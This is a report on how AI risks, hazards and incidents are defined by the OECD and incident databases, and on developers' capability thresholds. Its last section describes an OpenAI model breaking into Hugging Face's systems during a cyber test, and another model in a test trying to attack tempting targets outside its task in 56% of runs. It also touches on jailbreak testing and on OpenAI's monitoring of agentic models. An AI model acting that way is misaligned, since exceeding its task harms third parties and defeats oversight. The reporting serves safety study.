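# How to tell when an AI risk has become an actual harm

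## What hazards, incidents and near misses are

An AI risk combines the chance that an AI system will do harm with how bad that harm would be. Once the harm has occurred, the risk has materialised. Many cases between those two points are harder to name, and people who track AI failures use three terms for most of them. A *hazard* is an event or circumstance in which an AI system could plausibly lead to harm but has not yet done so. An *incident* is an event in which an AI system directly or indirectly led to harm. A *near miss* is an event that could easily have caused harm but did not, because something outside the system prevented it.

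Public databases, developers and regulators classify cases as hazards, incidents or near misses for different purposes. Databases collect failures so that researchers and developers can avoid repeating them, which is the AI Incident Database's stated purpose. Developers need to know which dangers call for stronger safeguards, and a foreseeable danger may be enough to justify them. Regulators need to know whether a legal duty has begun, such as the duty to report a "serious incident" under the EU AI Act or a "critical safety incident" under California's SB 53.

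### One chatbot, four outcomes

Suppose a company builds a chatbot that answers questions about medicines. Warfarin is a drug that slows blood clotting, and people who take it should generally avoid ibuprofen, a common painkiller, because the combination makes bleeding more likely. But when someone asks whether a patient on warfarin can take ibuprofen, the chatbot sometimes answers yes.

A tester at the company finds the flaw before release, so no patient has seen the answer and nobody is hurt. The flaw is a hazard because it could plausibly lead to someone being hurt.

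The company's fix is incomplete, and the chatbot goes on sale. A man on warfarin with a sore knee asks the question, reads the wrong answer and goes to bed without taking anything. The error has reached someone it could injure, but it is still only a hazard because he did not act on it. Calling it a near miss would stretch the term, because he never set out to take the pill and so nobody stepped in to stop him.

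A week later a woman gets the same answer and believes it. She takes a packet of ibuprofen to the pharmacy counter with her warfarin prescription, and the pharmacist refuses to sell her the ibuprofen. This is a near miss because the chatbot had already done everything it would have done in a case that ended in injury, and only the pharmacist, who had no connection with the chatbot, protected her from a bleed.

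A third patient already has ibuprofen at home. He takes it for several days and develops nosebleeds that send him to his doctor. This is an incident, because the risk has caused actual harm.

The chatbot gave all three patients the same answer. Their outcomes differed because of a man's indifference, a pharmacist's alertness and what was in a cupboard. So a flaw that hasn't hurt anyone yet may be no less serious than one that has. The hazard also remains after an incident, and the next person who asks is in the same danger until the company fixes the flaw.

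### The OECD's definitions

The most widely borrowed definitions come from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that sets common standards for its mostly wealthy member countries. Perset and Aranda (2024) wrote them in *Defining AI incidents and related terms* after surveying more than thirty frameworks, standards and laws. They start by distinguishing potential harm from actual harm, which they describe as a risk that has materialised.

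An AI incident, on the OECD's definition, is "an event, circumstance or series of events" in which an AI system leads to harm, "directly or indirectly", through its development, its use or a malfunction. The harm must be of one of four kinds:

- injury or other harm to the health of a person or a group;
- disruption to the management and operation of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of the laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
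- harm to property, communities or the environment.

An AI hazard is defined in the same way as an AI incident, with the same four harms, except that the system "could plausibly lead to" them. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* also gives both definitions. It is the guide to a service that uses language models to find incidents and hazards in news from around the world.

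The four headings are broader than their wording suggests. Perset and Aranda put psychological harm under health. Hate speech, disinformation and damage to a person's reputation go under rights, while financial loss and damage to a company's reputation go under property. Harm to an election counts as disruption of critical infrastructure in countries that classify elections that way, and as harm to communities elsewhere. "Use" includes deliberate and accidental misuse, so an incident can occur without a software malfunction. An incident can also occur before a product is released, because training a model on protected material may infringe copyright.

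The OECD defines two categories more severe than an ordinary incident. A *serious incident* is an incident that involves a death or serious harm to health, a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure, a serious violation of rights, or serious harm to property, communities or the environment. A *disaster* is a serious incident that disrupts the functioning of a community or a society and may test or exceed its ability to cope with its own resources. The matching category for potential harm is a *serious hazard*, which could plausibly lead to a serious incident or a disaster.

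The case of the man with the nosebleeds is an incident. It would have been a serious incident if he had bled into his stomach and died. A disaster would involve harm on a much larger scale, for example if a national health service relied on the chatbot for its medicines advice and the chatbot misled more people than a region's hospitals could treat.

The OECD does not specify exactly when an incident becomes serious. Perset and Aranda call the judgement highly dependent on context and expect each jurisdiction to make it differently. They also allow small incidents to add up to a serious one, which is part of the reason for the phrase "series of events" in the definition. For example, forty patients with nosebleeds might qualify as a serious incident even though one would not, but the definition doesn't set a number.

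The OECD's expert group first ranked near misses between hazards and incidents, then moved them into hazards because its members saw no objective way to decide when a hazard had come close enough to harm. That concern is fair, but the label no longer shows how close an event came to harm. The tester's discovery and the pharmacist's refusal are now both hazards, although in the second case a single conversation kept a patient from injury.

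### Databases with a wider definition

The AI Incident Database (AIID) is a public archive in which human editors group press reports, court documents and other sources by the event they describe. The current version of its handbook, *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), defines an incident differently, as "an alleged harm or near harm event to people, property, or the environment" that implicates an AI system.

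The AIID's definition differs from the OECD's in two ways. It includes "near harm", which covers the woman at the pharmacy, and it includes harm that is only "alleged". The OECD's definition requires that harm occurred, whereas the AIID needs only a public source that credibly claims it did, and its editors do not rule on every disputed fact. If the chatbot's maker insisted that the nosebleeds had some other cause, the case could still go into the database, with "reportedly" in the title. In practice, the OECD's monitor also depends on such claims, since the OECD does not independently verify the news articles the monitor uses.

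The AI Incident Database (AIID) keeps a separate category, the *issue*, for an alleged harm or near harm that "has yet to occur or be detected". One example is a news story about researchers who fooled image-recognition software by slightly altering street signs. The editors class it as an issue because nobody had yet exploited the weakness. Atherton and McGregor also discuss a case very like the man with the sore knee, in which a chatbot gives an incorrect answer that no one relies on. They usually treat such a case as an issue or a plain product error.

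The words "or be detected" matter because harm can occur without anyone linking it to an AI system. Suppose the doctor who treats the nosebleeds never asks why the man took ibuprofen. The harm meets the OECD's definition of an incident whether or not anyone knows about it. But no source connects it with the chatbot, so the AIID could contain at most an issue report about the flaw.

The third collection is the AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) repository. According to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, it began in June 2019 as a private project on the reputational risks of AI and has since become an independent public resource. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) quotes its definition, which covers a sudden event that becomes public as a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis and that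 "causes or potentially causes harm". *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) reproduces another version, which includes the disruption and the publicity but doesn't mention harm. The emphasis on publicity makes sense for a project that began with reputational risk, since an event that stays private doesn't damage anyone's reputation. Read literally, "sudden" would exclude harm that builds up slowly, which the OECD's term "circumstance" covers.

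The classification of the chatbot's four outcomes depends on which of the three definitions is used. The entries for AIAAIC are based on the wording of its definition, and its editors might classify a particular case differently.

| What happened | OECD | AIID | AIAAIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tester finds the flaw | Hazard | Issue at most | Not an incident while it stays private |
| A patient ignores the wrong answer | Hazard | Usually an issue or a product error | Probably not an incident, for want of any disruption or loss |
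| A pharmacist stops the sale | Hazard | Incident, as near harm | Doubtful: harm was possible, but there was no clear disruption or loss |
| A patient has nosebleeds | Incident | Incident, once a public source reports it | Incident, if it becomes public and counts as a loss |

*When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), a study of how organisations respond to AI failures, drew 7,027 entries from the OECD's monitor, 1,478 from AIAAIC and 1,200 from the AIID. Of the three, the OECD has the strictest definition of an incident, but it supplied by far the most entries. Its monitor also includes hazards and scans the news automatically every day, while the AIID relies on people to review each case. The totals are therefore a very poor way to compare how much harm each body has found.

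Some other industries use "incident" to mean nearly the opposite of what the OECD means. In aviation, an incident is an event that substantially raises the risk of an accident. *When AI Systems Fail*, the Partnership on AI article that introduced the AIID, gives the example of a small cockpit fire, which is an incident if the crew put it out quickly and an accident if it burns them. An aviation incident can therefore be what the OECD would call a hazard. The article attributes an eightyfold fall in deaths since 1970 to decades of improvements prompted by such incidents. This is the best argument for recording near misses in AI too, because they reveal the same faults as accidents without anyone being hurt.

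Agreement on what counts as an "AI incident" does not look close. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), whose working definition includes near misses, found no consensus on the term as of July 2025. A year later, Sidhu and colleagues still listed it as an open problem whether events with unrealised harm should count. They did find that, roughly speaking, the OECD and most lawmakers reserve the term for events where harm has occurred. This is understandable where a definition can put a company under a legal obligation, but including a doubtful case matters much less in an archive meant for learning.

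### Five questions behind the label

Whatever term a body uses, its decision depends on five questions: did a specific event happen, was there harm, did AI cause it, was it serious enough, and is it one event or many? Each of these can be hard to answer, even in the seemingly simple nosebleed case.

The event here is that this man asked a chatbot a particular question on a certain evening and got a particular answer, which is more specific than the general complaint that chatbots give bad medical advice. The best proof of the event is a chat log that the company has and the public does not. The proof of harm is in the doctor's notes. Neither document settles whether the answer caused the harm. Perhaps he had taken ibuprofen for his knee for years and would have taken it whatever the chatbot told him. Neither the OECD nor the AIID requires AI to be the sole cause, but if the answer changed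 nothing, it is hard to see how the system led to the harm even indirectly.

Definitions of an incident differ in how serious the harm must be. The AIID accepts fairly minor harm if it goes beyond ordinary inconvenience, so a series of nosebleeds that needed a doctor would probably qualify. The nosebleeds would probably fall well short of the "serious harm to a person's health" in the EU's definition. The same event can therefore count as an incident for a public archive but not for a regulator, without either being mistaken. The developer already had enough reason to act when the tester first reported the flaw.

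It can also be unclear how many incidents to count. If forty patients read the same wrong answer and bleed on forty different days, an editor could open one record, because the injuries share one flaw and one company, or forty, because each patient was injured separately. Sidhu and colleagues also list as unsolved how to count a recurring failure and how to count harm from a single model that is spread across many people.

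## How incident databases decide what to record

The AI Incident Database (AIID) and the OECD's monitor both depend mainly on news reports. At the AIID, human editors read each submission and decide whether it describes an incident. They are slow and fairly strict. The OECD uses language models to make that decision for about a thousand news events a day. This covers far more of the world's news, but some of the models' decisions are hard to defend. In November 2026, for example, the monitor labelled job cuts at the German software company SAP an incident, meaning that harm had occurred, although the press had reported only that SAP was considering the cuts.

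### How the AIID's editors decide

Most of the material in the AI Incident Database (AIID) comes from people who read about an AI failure and send in the article. Some contributors also set up keyword alerts or search for cases in other languages. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the database had received 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors, and held 1,460 incidents. Several articles often describe the same incident, so the difference between the two totals doesn't show how many submissions were rejected.

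An editor first stores the article as a report, which is the AIID's word for a source document, and then decides whether it supports an incident record. Version 2 of the handbook by Atherton and McGregor, dated 1 October 2026, gives editors five questions for that decision:

1. Is there a specific event? The editor must be able to point to a particular occurrence or a traceable series of them. A trend or a general risk is not enough.
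2. Is an AI system identifiable? The exact model can remain unknown, but the source has to establish that some AI capability played a part.
3. Did the AI system help to cause the event? The working test is whether the same harm would probably have happened without it.
4. Was there harm, or a credible near harm? A person, an institution or some other interest must have suffered something worse than ordinary inconvenience, or come close to it.
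5. Is the evidence adequate? At least one source must support the essential facts, and the editor must be able to express any doubts without turning the record into speculation.

Whether an AI error counts as an incident can depend on what happens next. Suppose a lawyer's chatbot makes up a court case. If the lawyer notices and deletes it from the draft, Atherton and McGregor would normally call it a product error or an issue. If the lawyer files the draft with the made-up case still in it, the same error becomes an incident because it now burdens the judge and the other side.

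The handbook also lists kinds of stories that editors should presume do not qualify. Some lack a specific event: forecasts, thought experiments, general criticism of a product, and statistics that nobody can trace to identifiable cases. Others describe an event but no real harm, as when a model fails a benchmark (a standard test of ability) and the error stays inside the test, when researchers demonstrate an attack that no criminal has used, or when a system has routine downtime. In a third group, AI is only a label or a business goal. For example, if a company's AI programme leaks employees' data because somebody set the ordinary access controls badly, the AIID leaves it out because no AI system caused the harm, even though the harm to employees is real.

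An editor can set these presumptions aside when a source documents a concrete event that passes the test. An outage that interrupted emergency care would qualify, but thousands of complaints about a chatbot being offline would not be enough, because there must be harm no matter how many people are affected.

In practice, the AIID is much stricter about whether something happened than about how bad it was. A court filing that someone later corrected, an unjustified account suspension, or a brief injury to someone's reputation may qualify. Atherton and McGregor warn editors against setting the bar so high that only severe injuries qualify, or so low that every software defect does.

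### The "issue" category

For its first two years, the AIID had no category for dangers that had not yet harmed anyone. Reports of them piled up in the review queue until *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) proposed one, called the issue. The idea came from computer security, where specialists list known vulnerabilities separately from the events in which they cause damage. Companies that run the vulnerable software can then fix it before a break-in.

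McGregor and colleagues classed some alarming news reports as issues rather than incidents. One described a Chinese "AI prosecutor" that could supposedly bring charges with 97% accuracy. They thought harm was inevitable, but none had happened yet. Another warned that deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio) endangered people who date online, but it gave no specific case.

A harder case concerned facial recognition at Israeli checkpoints for Palestinians. The AIID had received at least nine reports about it, which its editors kept in the database as issues until a report documented a Palestinian whom the system had misidentified. McGregor and colleagues recognised that the system's existence might already violate Palestinians' rights to privacy and non-discrimination, in which case the harm had occurred and the editors had no reason to wait for an error. But the checkpoint's human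 staff might impose much the same harm without the software, and then the software might not count as the cause.

The compromise is reasonable, but it shows a weakness in a test based on events. Surveillance can harm people even when it identifies them all correctly. The OECD's definition would fit the checkpoints more easily, because a "circumstance" can count as well as an event.

McGregor and colleagues also gave a practical argument for the second category. If governments begin to penalise companies for hiding incidents, a company that is unsure whether a failure counts as one would have a reason to disclose it under this category, which does not presume an incident, and settle the classification later.

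### Recording allegations

Because the AIID accepts unproven allegations, its editors word each record to show how well established the claim is. While a lawsuit is pending, they use "allegedly" or "reportedly" in the title. If a court or regulator finds a violation, they state the finding directly and, where useful, name the body that made it. If the company settles without admitting anything, they still describe the wrongdoing as alleged.

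Editors still have to judge the sources. Atherton and McGregor prefer a public document that directly establishes the event, such as a court filing or recall notice, followed by an independent news report with clear sourcing. They also tell editors to reconsider a record when later reporting undermines it, for example if a forensic report that identified a video as a deepfake turns out to be forged. If nobody can support the claim that AI was involved, editors may have to remove the case from the incident collection.

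The AIID cannot realistically require proof. It has no power to demand a company's logs, and if it waited for court rulings, it would miss most cases and record the rest years late. As a result, unproven accusations and official findings count equally in any total of its records.

### How the OECD's models decide

The OECD's monitor takes its news from Event Registry, a service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into an "event". The monitor retrieves the events that Event Registry has tagged with a concept such as "machine learning", "facial recognition" or "self-driving car". According to the OECD's methodology page, language models from OpenAI carry out the remaining steps.

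A small model, GPT-4o mini, reads a summary of each event and discards events that seem unrelated to any incident or hazard. A larger model, GPT-4o, reads the remaining summaries and labels each event an incident, a hazard or unrelated. The models then repeat the procedure on each article in the event, using the article's text. If the article labels differ from the label based on the summary, the event takes the most common article label. For example, an event that GPT-4o first labelled an incident becomes a hazard if two of its three articles are labelled hazards. If no article is labelled an incident or a hazard, the monitor drops the event.

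A third model, o3-mini, then writes a title, a summary and details such as the type of harm and the people affected. It works from three articles by different outlets, which the monitor chooses by each outlet's ranking in its own country. The model also checks whether the event duplicates an existing entry. The OECD mentions no human review at any of these steps.

The article check is a sensible precaution because a summary can easily make a warning sound like an accident. But the check can only relabel or remove events that passed the first filter. If GPT-4o mini wrongly discards an event based on its summary, no later step restores it.

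About 1,000 events a day go into the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. The OECD gives the number that come out as incidents and hazards as "around 10" a day in one place on its page and an average of 30 in another. Mengesha and colleagues found 14,530 entries earlier in 2026, and by 27 November the live site showed about 19,438, an increase of about 4,900. At ten a day, the monitor could have added only about 3,300 entries since the start of the year, so 30 is probably closer, unless the OECD also added a large number of older events.

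The methodology page appears not to have changed since 2025. An OECD copy from that year lists the same steps, the same three models and the same two daily figures. But the monitor itself seems to have changed. The live site publishes a short machine-written reason for each label, and these reasons include two categories that are not on the page, "Complementary Information" and "Beneficial Use". The first seems to mean an update on a past incident or a response to one. The OECD has therefore probably revised its instructions to the models. It may also have replaced the models, which were all more than a year and a half old by November 2026, so researchers cannot rely on the page to find out which model labelled a recent entry.

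### Three entries from November 2026

On 26 November the monitor added an entry titled "SAP Plans Major Layoffs Amid AI-Driven Business Restructuring". The summary was more tentative, describing SAP as "considering" layoffs of at least 10,000 people, about 9% of its staff, as it moved to an "AI-first strategy".

Press reports were also tentative. Dina (2026), in *SAP ‘continuously reviews its organization’ as 10,000 job cuts loom*, cited Bloomberg and reported that SAP was weighing the cuts. The News International's *SAP eyes 10,000 job cuts in AI-driven restructuring* (2026) cited unnamed people familiar with the matter. Within a few lines, it described SAP as "considering" cuts, "evaluating" them and "preparing to implement" them, so a model that reads the article has to choose between different descriptions of SAP's plans.

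The monitor labelled the event an incident on the grounds that AI had a pivotal role in a "restructuring that causes harm to employees through job losses". But the restructuring had only been proposed, and under the OECD's own definitions, a plan that could plausibly lead to harm is a hazard.

The same reason also conflicts with the OECD's definition of harm. It classes the job losses as "harm to groups of people and communities", but the OECD's heading about groups of people covers injury or harm to their *health*. Financial loss comes under harm to property, which would have been a better fit and matches the entry's own field for the type of harm, "Economic/Property". So the layoffs might well count as harm under the property heading once they happened.

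The next day the monitor recorded a forecast by JP Morgan Wealth Management that AI could displace up to 24 million knowledge workers' jobs worldwide within five years. The report suggested that much of the loss might come from employers leaving posts unfilled. This time the monitor labelled the entry a hazard, because the harm was "potential and projected". That is the right reading of the OECD's definitions, and it applies equally to SAP.

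The third entry, also from 27 November, concerned Nikola Jurkovic, an AI safety researcher who warned that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm by 2027 and put the chance of severe outcomes by 2030 at 50%. The monitor labelled the warning a hazard, on the grounds that the harm was plausible but had not occurred.

The AIID's five questions lead to a different result for SAP. The answers below follow from the handbook's wording, and an editor might decide differently.

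| AIID question | SAP considers job cuts | JP Morgan forecasts job losses | Jurkovic warns of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific event? | No, only a plan under discussion | No, a forecast | No, a warning |
| Identifiable AI system? | Doubtful: AI tools in general | No | No |
| Did AI help to cause it? | Unclear | No event to explain | No event to explain |
| Harm or near harm? | Not yet | Not yet | Not yet |
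| Adequate evidence? | Of a plan, not of harm | Of a forecast only | Of a warning only |
| **AIID result** | Issue at most | Issue at most | Issue at most |
| **OECD label** | Incident | Hazard | Hazard |

The forecast and the warning are classified in nearly the same way under both methods, since an issue is roughly the AIID's equivalent of a hazard. Jurkovic also cited recent cyberattacks that involved AI. An AIID editor could open an incident record for any of those attacks that passed the test, but the warning itself would not count as an incident.

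If SAP makes the cuts, the harm will be clear. Losing a job is worse than ordinary inconvenience, so it would meet the AIID's low threshold for severity. Whether editors record the case would then depend on AI's role in the cuts. If SAP used software to choose whom to dismiss, an editor could identify the system, the decision and the people harmed. If SAP dismissed people to free money for AI products, the cuts would fund AI rather than result from it. The hardest case to judge would be if AI tools took over part of the employees' work and managers then decided how many people they still needed.

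The two methods agree more easily when the event is a specific crime. On 26 November the monitor also recorded the arrest of a former deputy mayor in Australia, whom police accused of using AI to turn photographs of a child into abuse material. That case would probably pass all five of the AIID's questions, but an AIID editor would keep "allegedly" in the record until a court ruled. The monitor uses the word in its summary but treats the accusation as fact when it explains its label.

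### Where the two methods go wrong

Neither database can record a harm that never reaches a public source. Mengesha and colleagues describe several filters that a harm must pass before a database records it. Somebody has to notice the harm and recognise that AI was responsible. A record of it has to survive and reach someone willing to report it. The database then has to pick up that report, and the case has to fit the database's definition. A chatbot's shocking answer in English passes these filters easily, but a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes of a non-English-speaking country may never be recorded, because no single applicant can see the pattern or afford to sue over it.

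The monitor's automation helps with only one of these filters, whether the database picks up a published report, but it helps considerably there. The top 20 entries on its list on 27 November came from 13 countries, counting the Holy See, and only four were about the United States. To match that range, the AIID would need contributors who read Portuguese, Korean and Estonian news. Atherton and McGregor acknowledge that their archive probably overrepresents wealthy countries, prominent companies and reporting in English. They also caution that a country with no records may still have had incidents.

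A drawback of wide coverage is that the press reports many things that are not events. Of those 20 entries, nine were incidents and 11 were hazards. Five of the hazards were general warnings or forecasts: besides Jurkovic and JP Morgan, they came from Pope Leo XIV, an official of the Bank of Japan and the head of Germany's financial regulator. A speech about AI-enabled cyberattacks can be recorded as another hazard if it gets enough coverage, even though it does not make such an attack any more likely. The number of hazards therefore depends partly on how often prominent people talk about AI, which fits the OECD's own description of the service as an "automated media discourse monitor".

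Mengesha and colleagues noticed the same tendency among the monitor's incidents. Its filters admit articles that combine several cases into one story, explain a pattern or describe a possible vulnerability. One of the November entries, for example, covered more than a thousand data breaches in South Korea and attributed them to AI-driven hacking. An AIID entry would need to be about a particular breach.

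Unverified claims are a more serious problem for the monitor than for the AIID. Neither body establishes whether the news is true, but the AIID's editors have to open the source and compare it with the record. In an entry from November 2026, the monitor's summary dates the Korean breaches to the first ten months of 2023. Either the year is wrong or the news was three years old, and an editor would probably have noticed the discrepancy.

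The monitor's majority rule does not make up for the missing check, because it counts articles, and articles about the same event are often not independent. If five outlets rewrite one Bloomberg report, all five votes rest on the same sources. The vote therefore measures how the press told the story. It works well for catching a misleading summary, but not for finding out whether anyone was harmed.

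The tone of an article can also mislead a model. The AI Incident Database's *Scalable AI Incident Classification* describes a language-model tool that sorts the database's incidents by type of harm and rates their severity. Its developers found that commentary in the original reports contributed to wrong classifications, so they gave the model that rates severity only structured information about the harm. The OECD's article check uses the content of the articles, which can include such commentary. *AI Harmonics* (2025), which presents a framework for assessing AI risks, found that the monitor is often inconsistent in identifying who was affected, especially when the harm is complex or poorly reported.

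A database may also record a suspicion after an investigation has failed to support it. South Korea's health ministry investigated whether candidates had used AI to cheat in medical licensing exams, found no evidence that they had, and attributed the rise in perfect scores to other factors. The monitor recorded this as a hazard because AI could plausibly help unqualified people become doctors. That may be true, but the investigation gave no new reason to believe it. Under Atherton and McGregor's rules, a finding that AI played no part counts against keeping a case.

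How broadly the OECD defines harm is a policy choice, and there is a reasonable case for including layoffs. People who lose their jobs lose income, and governments tracking the effects of AI have good reason to care about that. But a dismissal can be lawful and can have many causes. If every restructuring in which a company mentions AI becomes an incident, the category will include ordinary business decisions alongside deaths and wrongful arrests. A workable compromise would be to include layoffs only after they have happened, and only when a source shows what role AI played in them.

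Mengesha and colleagues defend using imperfect databases. They argue that AI harm is so underreported that even a database that counts some incidents twice probably gives a reasonable minimum for most kinds of harm. This argument is persuasive for duplicates, because each one records a real harm, but it does not cover an entry like SAP's, where the harm had not occurred.

Researchers can remove such entries before counting incidents. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) did this in *Whose Risks Count?*, which compares incidents with what companies tell their investors about AI risks. They had a language model reread the monitor's summary of each event that the AIID and AIAAIC had not already covered, rather than rely on the monitor's labels. The model kept an event only if harm had occurred and an AI system had contributed to it. Malware counted only if the summary made clear that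 AI was part of how it worked. After merging duplicates, the researchers had 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to early September 2026, of which 6,129 came from the monitor.

The SAP entry is too recent for that list, but it should fail the screen because its summary describes layoffs that SAP was only considering. Job losses that have happened can qualify, since Allmendinger and colleagues' scheme has a category for them. They also used a language model for the screening, which suggests that automated screening can avoid the monitor's mistake over SAP. A model may do better when instructed to check first whether harm has occurred. On 100 incidents, their main model's labels, such as the type of risk and the organisation responsible, closely matched a human coder's, but that comparison did not cover the decision to keep or drop an entry.

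## What developers' safety frameworks measure

The companies that build the most capable AI models have published safety frameworks for judging dangers that have not yet hurt anyone, whereas incident databases start from actual or claimed harm. Most frameworks set *capability thresholds*, levels of ability at which the developer should add stronger safeguards. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compares these frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and describes thresholds as levels that "would pose severe risk". A model can therefore cross a threshold in a company's own tests without harming anyone, and that result is a hazard in the OECD's terms.

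### How the thresholds are worded

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, sets four thresholds:

- **Known chemical and biological weapons:** a model has "the ability to significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain such weapons and use them.
- **New chemical and biological weapons:** a model can replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a weapon that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19.
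- **Sabotage by AI systems:** people rely on AI systems so heavily, and give them so much access, that the systems could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely.
- **Automated research:** models can do, or dramatically speed up, the work of large teams of top researchers in fields such as weapons development or AI itself.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical, for each type of ability it tracks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two conditions for the Critical level in cybersecurity, either of which is enough. The first is that the model can find and build, without human help, working "zero-day exploits of all severity levels" against many hardened systems that people depend on. A zero-day exploit attacks a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about, and a hardened system has extra protection. The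 second condition is that the model can plan and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" given only a general goal.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) addresses "severe risks that may arise from the high-impact capabilities" of advanced models. The company calls its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels. It says it applies some safeguards before a model reaches these levels (Google DeepMind, 2025). In April 2026 it added Tracked Capability Levels in some fields.

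All three developers' frameworks are meant to prevent very large harms. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for dangers such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", and deliberately avoids any legal definition. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. If a medicines chatbot caused one fatal bleed, the OECD would call it a serious incident, but the harm would be far smaller than those the frameworks address. Anthropic deals with lesser harms through other policies, such as its rules for users.

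A developer can declare a threshold met before it has built the model it is worried about. Anthropic's threshold for automated research can be met if the company observes "or expect[s]" AI progress at twice the normal rate, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a company filing of 10 November 2026 in which Anthropic announced that it had met this threshold, based on "what we expect from future models and our overall ...". A day earlier, Anthropic had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the research. An editor at the AI Incident Database would classify such a forecast as an issue at most.

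### Two decisions under uncertainty

When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic became the first developer to strengthen its safeguards without knowing whether a model had crossed the relevant threshold. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* then in force allowed a model to be released with ordinary safeguards only if its abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could significantly help someone with basic training make a biological weapon, but the model knew enough about the subject that the company could not rule this out as it had for earlier models.

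Anthropic therefore released Opus 4 with stricter protections, called ASL-3. These included software that detects and blocks dangerous requests, and better security against theft of the model. The rule required these protections unless Anthropic could show that the model was safely below the threshold.

OpenAI made a similar decision in August 2026 about Astra, then an unreleased model, and described the process in public updates from the first test results to the release. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI had concluded this the night before, after several days of internal tests and advice from experts. It had rated earlier models no higher than High.

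Without waiting for a firmer result, the company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and limited the model's access to networks and tools. It also began to monitor Astra wherever the model worked as an agent, including during training.

Over the next few weeks OpenAI gathered better evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. That score is hard to interpret because Astra may have read about the flaws during training. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Astra succeeded far more often than OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also found and used two unreported flaws during the test.

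Experts then tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. For the browser, the model built an attack that could run commands on a person's computer once the browser opened a file. For the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user's account full control. On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so.

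At that level, OpenAI requires stronger safeguards during development as well as before release. It had to protect against criminals using Astra and against Astra taking harmful actions that nobody had authorised. OpenAI trained the model to refuse more requests for help with attacks. In tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because Astra did not refuse every request, OpenAI also used separate software to detect misuse and gave only a small group of testers access to the model's most advanced cyber abilities. It judged the remaining risk low enough to release Astra, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release on 3 September.

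OpenAI later judged that the precaution of 7 August had been justified, though it had no evidence that Astra had been used to attack anyone.

### What a real incident changes

Shortly before the Astra announcement, another OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI did not give that model its highest danger rating, Critical. Astra was the first to receive that rating, even though it had harmed nobody.

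The two decisions can be consistent. Breaking into one company does not prove that a model can break into "many" hardened systems, which the first condition for the Critical level requires. It is less clear whether the Hugging Face attack met the second condition, which requires only a new kind of attack on hardened targets from a general instruction. OpenAI did not explain in its August and September updates why the attack did not meet that condition.

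The incident led to major changes. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on the company's latest models intended for release. OpenAI also expanded its monitoring, which had not covered every training run in which models used tools. The new system is meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. Staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and are expected to pause the work if they can't. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

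OpenAI also used the incident to design a new test. It took the hardest tasks from the evaluation that had led to the attack and added tempting targets in the surrounding security systems, to see whether a model would attack those instead of solving its task. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach the targets in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. The test measures what a model tends to do more than what it is able to do. Astra was the more capable attacker, and a capability threshold alone would not reveal that it behaved much better.

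OpenAI chose to make these changes, which its two conditions for the Critical level would not have required. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework as its models approached or reached the framework's critical thresholds. OpenAI covers reportable incidents in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026. Its section on critical safety incidents describes detection, investigation and reporting to outside bodies. OpenAI (2026) says this document explains how its practices fit new laws and the EU's Code of Practice, while the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks.

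Anthropic's policy has no rule for incidents after release. The company must publish a Risk Report, an overall assessment of how dangerous its models are, every three to six months. It must also publish an additional analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks. A harmful event triggers neither duty unless it changes the company's view of a model. Anthropic could still consider an incident as "other evidence" in its next Risk Report. The policy leaves legal duties to separate documents.

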